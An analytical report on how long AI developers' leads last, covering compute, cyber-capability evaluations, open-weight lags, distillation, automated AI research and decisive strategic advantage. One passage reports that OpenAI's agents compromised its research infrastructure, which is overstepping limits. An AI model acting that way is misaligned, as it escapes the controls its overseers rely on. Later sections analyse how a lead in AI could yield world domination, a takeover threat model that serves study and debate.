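| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 25, 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.8 | 142.3 to 153.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 | 146.4 to 157.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 27, 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 | 145.1 to 154.6 |

Grok 4 apparently used 7.6 times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored 2.6 points lower on Epoch AI's index. The error ranges overlap so much that the two models may be equally capable. An earlier version of the index fixed GPT-5 at 150 and gave Grok 4 a range of 145.1 to 149.4, which just excludes a tie.

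The compute figures are less certain than the scores. If GPT-5 used three times its estimated compute and Grok 4 used a third of its estimate, the difference between them would disappear. No plausible error of that kind would eliminate the difference between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5, which reached about the same score six and a half months later with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute.

It would be easy to conclude that compute hardly matters, but a study of many more models points the other way. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and estimated the equation

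*ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder*

where *y* is the score after a correction for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer, which, unlike the score, has no ceiling. The period term captures progress that everyone shares, and the developer term captures a company's "secret sauce", such as better data or engineering. Each tenfold increase in compute added 0.79 to the log-odds.

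The team attributed 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute. Between early 2023 and late 2024, shared progress had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute, while the compute used for the top-scoring model rose by a factor of about 5,000.

The result for the best models depends mainly on two, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The team had to rely on outside estimates for large closed models, and its figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 13 times Epoch AI's estimate. The improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 was 2.5 in log-odds. In the regression, compute contributed 2.9, partly offset by GPT-4.5's poor efficiency. With Epoch AI's figure and the same coefficient, compute's contribution falls to about 2.0. That is still four-fifths of the improvement, so the conclusion holds even if the team's figure is 13 times too high. It also held when the team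 excluded the most doubtful compute estimates.

The same study found that even among models from a single developer, those near the top of the efficiency range got 41 times as much from their compute as those near the bottom. A 7.6-fold difference between two models is well within that spread, which helps explain Grok 4. Compute explains why the best models of 2025 were so much better than those of 2022, but it poorly predicts which of two rivals will win in a given month.

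Mertens and colleagues left out models that reason step by step because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. When they added ten of these models, compute remained the largest factor but explained less of the progress among the top models. Their data also end before GPT-5 and Grok 4, so the study covers a period when developers still relied mainly on pre-training.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

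Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a better-documented case of a sudden lead, though only in one field. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, but gave only around 40 organizations access because it considered the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws too dangerous for wider release. The company expected other developers to take 6 to 18 months to release something similar, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*.

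OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later, and within a month Anthropic's estimate looked badly wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on the institute's hardest short tasks, with 71.4% against 68.6%.

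However, AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for GPT-5.5 by then. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to prove that a model with six successes is better than one with three.

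Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives stronger evidence because it combines about fifteen tests. On that measure, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. Several of the tests that had shown a tie were so easy that neither model could score much higher. GPT-5.5 had also matched only an early version of Mythos. The lead Anthropic described was that of a stronger version, which it had given to its partners in April.

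Epoch AI found that the lead was clearer in exploiting known flaws than in discovering new ones. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and then both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 went well above that trend. AISI could not tell whether this jump was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Its longest task took human experts 12 hours, and only six tasks took them eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could no longer measure the limit of its ability.

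AISI built harder tests, and by December it could mostly answer whether Mythos Preview was an isolated spike. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI calls this a rapid advance since April. Mythos Preview was therefore not a spike, because at least one rival later solved a harder problem than the one Mythos was known for solving.

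It is less certain that the trend itself became faster. If Mythos Preview was 7 months early, the old trend would have reached its level around November 2026, with an error range of July 2026 to May 2027. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, which fits both a faster trend and the old one. AISI has not yet reported how other developers' models do on Zero Energy, so the result does not show who leads now.

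### Average lags

The lead measured in a single case depends heavily on when a rival releases its next model. Average leads vary less, but they depend a great deal on the method used to measure them.

Epoch AI measured how far Chinese models lagged American ones on its capabilities index for each day from 2023 to about the end of 2025. It defined the lag as the time since the best American model had scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, and it treated scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. American models led the index throughout the period.

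Epoch AI used a more lenient rule for open-weight models. It resampled the test results many times and counted an open model as matching an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. By that rule, open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. The average lag rises to six months if the open model's best estimate must be higher than the closed model's.

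In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a simpler method. For each open model, he looked for the first public closed model to reach its score on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open model on December 3 was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

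The security figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings. AISI found that leading open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier through most of 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed.

| Follower and field | Period or date | Lag behind the leader | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
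| Chinese models, general | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, general | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, general | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
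| Open-weight models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general | December 3, 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, general | December 3, 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

These lags are all measured in calendar time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and its lag then grew by 29 days because time passed and the model didn't change.

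The measured gap between models depends as much on the choice of index as on the date. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 the day after its announcement in July. It put the model 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on Artificial Analysis' main index, which gives 58% of its weight to coding and agentic work, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary Epoch score. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of three leading closed models at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

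Analysts disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses the Artificial Analysis index and finds that the lag fell from nearly 10 months in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. The findings differ because the second trend starts a few weeks later, after DeepSeek had narrowed the gap with R1, a reasoning model that matched an OpenAI model from about four months earlier.

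A leader planning ahead cares more about how long its present model will stay unmatched. In July scaling01 projected that Moonshot would reach Mythos Preview's general level in late December, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview was announced. Moonshot may have reached it sooner, because by November its Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index, and scaling01 thought Fable 5 was only slightly weaker than Mythos Preview. That would make the catch-up time about seven months, though the comparison mixes two indexes.

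### Why the real gap may be larger

Published lags compare only public models, and the leaders have better ones they haven't released. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview since February 24, six weeks before it was announced. If followers release their models as soon as they are ready, such a delay makes them look six weeks closer than they are. Followers may hold models back too, so the size of this error is unknown, but a leader has more reason to wait. It has more time for safety tests, and governments and criminals are most interested in its newest model. Epoch AI also leaves out some of the strongest models because it can score only those with enough public test results.

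Training aimed at tests also hides some of the gap between open and closed models. Developers can train models for public tests more easily than for tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models* puts open models 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. It uses about 110 comparisons, each measuring how long an open model took to match a closed model's earlier score.

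Some of this difference may come from the tests rather than the models. Testers often run Chinese models through outside providers to keep the questions secret, and these providers sometimes run them badly. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests. Both problems would exaggerate the gap, but they probably do not explain all of it, because Kimi K3 also did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that are mostly secret.

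Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks Chinese developers pay slightly more attention to tests than American developers do, but says it would be naive to attribute their success to that. He expects open models to struggle more as developers move from coding, where plenty of material is available on the internet, to law, accounting and health care, where the data are private.

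### Copying and chip limits

Followers can keep up by distilling a rival's model. Anthropic has repeatedly said that it traced such attempts to Chinese laboratories. scaling01 notes that even using a stronger model to grade a weaker one's answers could count as distillation, which makes the practice hard to define and measure. Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025. Distillation would produce this pattern, but followers may also improve faster simply because the leaders have shown them what to aim for.

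American companies and agencies tightened their defenses in the summer and autumn of 2026, and Chinese developers released no new flagship model for about two months. Many people saw the pause as proof that the Chinese developers had depended on copying. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro then cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. Moonshot says the gains in the earlier K3 came mainly from its own changes to the model's design.

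K3.1 Pro is evidence against the idea that Chinese progress is all copying, but much weaker evidence that copying contributes little. Moonshot could have trained it partly on answers collected before the defenses improved, and nobody outside the companies knows how well those defenses work.

Kimi K3 did relatively badly on security tasks. In a joint test by the British and American governments' AI institutes, it was the best open-weight model but far behind the American leaders. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, which means training on another model's answers, as a possible explanation. A follower using this method can copy only what the leader's public model will answer, and OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their public models' answers on security.

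Methods can spread through purchased practice tasks as well as copied answers. Developers now train models on large collections of these tasks, which they often buy from specialist firms. Lambert reports that leading American companies pay very high prices for new collections and that followers, many of them Chinese, buy the same ones later at a steep discount. Blocking distillation would not stop these sales.

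The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, revising the limits several times. So far the limits have not kept Chinese models far behind on tests. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, scored within two points of it with about an eleventh of the estimated compute. But no Chinese model had taken first place on Epoch AI's index by the end of 2025, as Mertens and colleagues would expect of developers with less compute. Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country's chips can run.

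A chip limit delays a follower less the better it can copy the leader. By the earlier catch-up arithmetic, cutting the growth of a follower's compute from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year would delay it by 13 months in matching a tenfold run if it gained nothing from better algorithms. If it improved its efficiency 20-fold a year, partly by learning from the leader, the delay would be only about a month. A government that limits chips but not copying may therefore gain very little time.

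## Whether AI that does AI research would make a lead grow

The catch-up calculations so far assume that a developer's rate of progress does not depend on how good its models already are. This may be wrong for AI, though it is reasonable for ships, since owning the *Great Eastern* did little to help anyone design the next ship. Models increasingly do the programming, testing and analysis that make up much of the work of building a new model. The developer with the best model would then also have the best help building the next one, so its lead could grow.

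### How the loop works

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine an AI system that can do all of AI R&D, from choosing research questions to building and testing the next model. They ask whether it could keep speeding up progress through better software.

If the system finds a better algorithm, the same chips can run more copies of the system, or a more capable version, so it does more research each month and should find the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work.

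A single number, *r*, shows which effect wins. Suppose that each time the total research done so far doubles, the efficiency of the software doubles *r* times. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but the AI doing the research has become twice as productive. So

*time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2*

If the first doubling takes a year and *r* is 2, the next two take eight and a half months and six months. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes a year. If *r* is one half, the next two take two years and four years, so progress slows. Taken literally, an *r* of 2 would produce infinite progress within about three and a half years, so some physical limit would have to stop the acceleration first.

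Eth and Davidson conclude from past research on algorithms that the loop of AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns. Their argument concerns a system that does all the research. Until AI can do that, the work left to people limits how fast research goes. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their usual speed, research would go only five times as fast.

### Is compute the bottleneck?

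More researchers may not help much without more chips. Eth and Davidson consider two such obstacles. Training a model from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often requires experiments that use a lot of compute. They think a developer might get around both, since better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

The disagreement is mostly about how many experiments better thinking can replace. If every improvement needs a fixed number of large trial runs, ten times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips will make no more progress. They will make more if they can choose better experiments or learn enough from small ones. But small experiments can mislead, because they would understate the value of changes whose benefits grow with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues attributed most algorithmic progress up to 2023 to such changes.

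OpenAI's researchers seem to find compute scarcer than people. The company asked them how much they would give up to keep their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If those two losses are equally bad, cutting compute would hurt more than cutting headcount by the same percentage. However, the question was hypothetical.

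In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop of AI doing AI research would have to be five to ten times as strong as it appears in current data just to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

AI that speeds up AI research could help a leader even if the feedback loop is too weak to cause runaway progress. If better models make research even 20% faster, the developer that has them first gets a speedup its rivals lack. How much of this advantage it keeps depends on how quickly its rivals learn from it.

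### A model of leader and follower

Gan describes a follower that advances in two ways. It does its own research, at a speed *a*, and each month it also closes a fixed share *δ* of the gap *G* by learning from the leader. Its total speed is *a* + *δG*. If the leader advances at speed *ν*, the gap changes each month by

*ν − a − δG*

When this is zero, both move at the same speed and the gap stays constant. Solving for the gap gives

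*G\* = (ν − a) ÷ δ*

If the leader gains one point a month and the follower's own research adds 0.4 points, the gap settles at 5.6 points with Gan's value for *δ*, 0.106. A wider gap shrinks because the follower learns enough from the leader to outpace it, and a narrower gap grows because the follower has less to learn.

If the leader halts and the follower does no research of its own, only diffusion closes the gap. The gap then halves about every six and a half months (ln 2 ÷ 0.106). It never quite reaches zero, because the follower has less and less left to copy, so the follower needs some research of its own to catch up fully.

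The same half-life applies to a one-off leap by a leader that keeps advancing. Suppose the gap is at its settled value of 5.6 points and an outlier project adds ten more. If both sides then return to their old speeds, the extra ten points shrink to five after six and a half months, 2.8 after a year and 0.8 after two years. A leap twice as large would have the same half-life. In this model, a single leap has no permanent effect on the gap unless it also changes how fast either side advances.

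Research by AI could make that change. If better tools double both sides' own research speeds, *ν − a* doubles and so does the settled gap, to 11.3 points. The gap grows even though both sides benefit equally, because the follower still learns only about a tenth of it each month. The calendar lag stays at 5.6 months because the leader now advances twice as fast.

In Gan's full model, each side's research also speeds up as its own AI improves. The scale runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and research becomes ten times as productive for the same compute between those points. Compute also doubles every six months, so it quadruples each year. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so this growth adds a further doubling of the pace each year.

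The following path comes from putting Gan's published values into these equations, with both sides at full speed and a scale from 0 to 100.

| Months after the start | Leader | Follower | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 months |
| 6 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 5.9 months |
| 12 | 29.4 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 5.7 months |
| 18 | 100 | 35.5 | 64.5 | 4.9 months |

The gap in ability grows elevenfold while the lag falls by more than a month. If research were already speeding up in this way, someone who compared models only by the months between them would miss the speedup, and could even conclude that the follower was catching up.

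### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are assumptions taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose *a* and *δ* to match them, so the 0.106 is not a measurement of how fast AI methods spread.

Small changes in the starting assumptions matter a lot. In a simpler version with constant research speeds and the same 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lag implies that the follower gets 94% of its progress from the leader, while an eight-month lag implies 58%.

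A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, assuming it learns nothing from the leader. It needs less than six months because compute has grown since the leader made the same progress. Gan's usual follower is much weaker, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's speed at the same level of ability. That may fit a country with few chips, but not OpenAI and Anthropic, which have similar resources.

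Gan also tests two ways of slowing the follower, and each adds less than three months to the 12-month catch-up time. Halving the rate of diffusion raises it to 14.9 months, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

The model may overstate the leader's advantage from the loop because it assumes that the follower does research with its own models, when a developer can often rent a rival's better one. A company that sells its best model also helps its competitors do research, so it gets an exclusive benefit only from a version it keeps to itself. AI agents might also speed up copying, which would raise *δ* as well as *ν*.

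### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work, up from less than one before June.

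The September figures also show that the agents still depended on people. Over the previous six months, someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI had far more compute than in 2025, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

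In November OpenAI published a second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), and estimated the share of tasks that agents finish without help. That share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that part of the increase may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to hand over.

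The results also varied widely by task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs for problems but in only 25% of attempts to write the code that serves models to users. Developers need both kinds of work, so an average success rate is a poor guide to how soon the whole process could run without people. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks.

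Judgment may be one of them. In interviews, OpenAI researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

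### Is progress actually faster?

AI agents can be busy without speeding up progress. The best outside test of whether they speed it up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

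Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The gap between Anthropic and all developers does not show that Anthropic sped up more than its rivals. METR says it could also be explained by Anthropic's earlier scores being too low or its models being less tuned to tests.

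Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the view that a shortage of chips is already stopping the loop. But outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

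Judging by Anthropic's figures, AI seems to help even with work it does not lead. The company estimates that its model Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. If that 26% had taken no human time and everything else had gone at its old pace, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast. If research was really about 1.9 times as fast, AI must have sped up much of the other work too, or something else must have contributed a lot.

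Public models as a group show less sign of acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. That is more than twice the rate for models that do not reason step by step, but the rate has not kept increasing.

### The case for slower change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI could transform society. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They think AI's effects will be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by how fast its abilities improve. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

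Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. The paper counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the label does not imply small effects.

Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, agrees that approval chains and procurement rules now hold organizations back more than the limits of AI's abilities do, but argues that managers can redesign them. A laboratory with a strong reason to hurry could do the same to avoid delay. An AI developer can test a new training method on its own computers and use it without outside approval, whereas a drug company may have to wait years for clinical trials.

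Another reply, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), defends the people who expect AI to improve itself soon. It separates their claims about where AI is heading from those about how fast and how far it will go. Williams argues against dismissing them partly because many well-informed people, some with impressive forecasting records, take them seriously. That is a good reason to plan for a strong loop but weak evidence that one exists, and it does not address Naam's estimate.

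Delays at OpenAI give Kapoor and colleagues some support. In July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks to improve security. In August it imposed more restrictions on its Astra model, and the computing power assigned to Astra-class models for this work fell by 59% in a week. But researchers moved other models onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the controls mostly shifted the research to other models.

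A laboratory could therefore automate its research quickly even if the rest of society changes slowly. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is a stronger objection to the idea that a lead in ability would immediately bring power over other countries.

### Starting the loop before rivals do

An outlier project could start the loop early if its one large run produced a model much better at research than any rival's. It would then need enough computing power to run many agents and test their ideas, which a project that rented chips only for the training run would not have. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, suggests that leading companies could extend their advantage through early access to their own models and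 large budgets for running them.

With this loop, the project would also have to outpace rivals that keep buying chips. A rival on the recent trend increases its effective compute 14-fold a year, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 5-fold from more computing power. If the project added no computers, it would have to double its algorithmic efficiency 2.6 times as often as the rival to keep up. If the growth of the rival's computing power slowed to 2.5-fold a year, 1.9 times as often would be enough.

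METR's estimate for Anthropic also happens to be 1.9, but it compares the company with its own past, and Anthropic was still adding compute. The project would need this advantage over rivals that also use AI in their research. It would also have to keep its discoveries secret, because any that leaked would speed up its rivals. If it kept its best model private for the same reason, it would give up revenue that could pay for the next run.

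It may already be too late for a government to be the first to use AI agents for AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both report that agents do a substantial part of their research, and both have spent much of 2026 learning what to delegate and how to check the work. A government that built a new laboratory would have to learn this while the companies kept improving. If it took over the companies instead, it would inherit their agents and staff, but it would be continuing a feedback loop that the companies had started.

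## When a lead becomes a strategic advantage

A state or company that got well ahead of its rivals in AI would still have to turn better models into power. The extreme case is what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world. According to Grace's reading guide to *Superintelligence*, the holder could then create a "singleton", a single authority strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems.

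To get that far, a leader needs a large enough gap, enough time to use it before rivals catch up, and the will to act. Bostrom treats will as separate from the advantage, so a leader can have a decisive advantage and decline to use it. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale makes will part of the definition, because an option that nobody would use gives no real power. A plague that killed 99% of humanity might be usable for a terrorist group but not for a democracy. Pimpale therefore asks whether an actor has the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own.

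Nuclear weapons make this test hard to pass. A leader that attacked a nuclear power would have to destroy nearly all of that power's weapons, prevent its government from ordering retaliation, or protect the leader's own population from the response.

### Could gradual progress be enough?

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a project could get that far ahead even if AI improves gradually, though many people who expect gradual improvement disagree. He starts from Christiano's forecast that the AI era will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast.

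Kokotajlo argues that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. He borrows the Elo scale from chess, on which a player with a 400-point advantage wins about nine games in ten, and guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. If progress became 10 times as fast, gaining the same advantage would take three years, or less than four months if it became 100 times as fast.

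A project could build such a lead by using everything that others publish and keeping its own discoveries secret. It would then always know more than anyone else, even if it produced fewer ideas than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo thought that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage at more than 30%, assuming Christiano's forecast is right.

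In 2014, Christiano replied that a secret project that sells nothing would fall behind, because companies trade for one another's private innovations and need equipment that only the rest of the economy can supply. He also doubted that a small group could outgrow everyone else, since a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to reach $10 trillion, still a modest share of world output. Anthropic now spends $40 billion a year on computing and would need a 250-fold gain to reach the same level. A participant in Grace's reading group objected that a project might need to overpower only the world's armies, which are a small part of the world economy.

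Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself: he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a field produces 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows, the leader is three years ahead. But if everyone starts innovating ten times as fast, rivals can produce 300 ideas in less than four months.

The lead that the project needs also shrinks tenfold, from 30 years to three, but the project still needs 3,000 secret ideas and still has 300. Because faster progress shortens the lead as well as making each month of it worth more, the leader benefits only if it also accumulates secret ideas faster than before, as it might if its own AI did much of its research. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of such a period would probably gain a decisive advantage.

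Today's AI leads are short compared with 30 years of industrial-era progress. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and the world would have to be changing about 50 times as fast as it did then for that gap to represent as much progress.

### The Gulf War comparison

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner makes the bolder claim that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He puts the coalition's technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

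Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two or three years would match the 20-to-30-year technology gap in the Gulf War. He says "mere months" could be decisive if AI improved itself very quickly. But a three-month lead would match the Gulf War gap only if military technology advanced 80 to 120 times as fast as normal.

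Another problem with the comparison is that the coalition had spent decades turning its technology into weapons and training people to use them, while the owner of a new AI model would start with designs. Pimpale notes that new weapons may require slow experiments and a lot of energy, may be hard to combine with existing forces, and may fail when first used. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the weapons in rapidly multiplying factories, though he concedes that unknown frictions could slow this down.

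Iraq had no nuclear weapons, either. Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence could find hidden submarines, send swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles, and build much better missile defenses. He cites an Iranian attack in which Israel and its allies intercepted 99% of 300 missiles. At that rate three missiles get through, which is an impressive result if they carry conventional warheads but a catastrophe if they carry nuclear ones.

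### What the nuclear monopoly achieved

One fairly close test is the 49 months from 1945 to 1949 when only the United States had nuclear weapons. For most of that time it had very few bombs. The table compares declassified figures from the Department of Energy (DOE) with the higher figures in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

| Year | Bombs, DOE | Combined power, megatons, DOE | Bombs, Gartner |
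|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

Few Americans knew these numbers at the time. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control, complained in 1949 that the public could not tell whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). The government did not publish its count for the early years until 1993.

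Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had a bomb. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which retells Bostrom's account, lists among them the mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell. It describes a hypothetical first strike on 20 Soviet cities. By the DOE count, the United States did not have 20 bombs until 1948. Its stockpile was 13 times as large in 1949 as in 1947, but by then the monopoly was almost over.

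Participants in Grace's reading group disagreed about whether a strike could have worked. One suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by using its first few bombs and quickly making more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that Stalin might have responded to losing a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. The second view seems more likely, because the United States had only nine bombs in 1946.

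American leaders also lacked the will. Several senior officers favored a preventive war, but Pimpale says the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president after the monopoly had ended, objected that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

President Truman tried diplomacy instead. He mentioned the new weapon to Stalin at Potsdam in the summer of 1945, and until 1949 his administration used the bomb and the secrecy around it to strengthen its position, as Turchetti describes. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. No country could have vetoed penalties for violations, and the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors before the Americans shared anything. Stalin refused because America's allies could easily outvote him.

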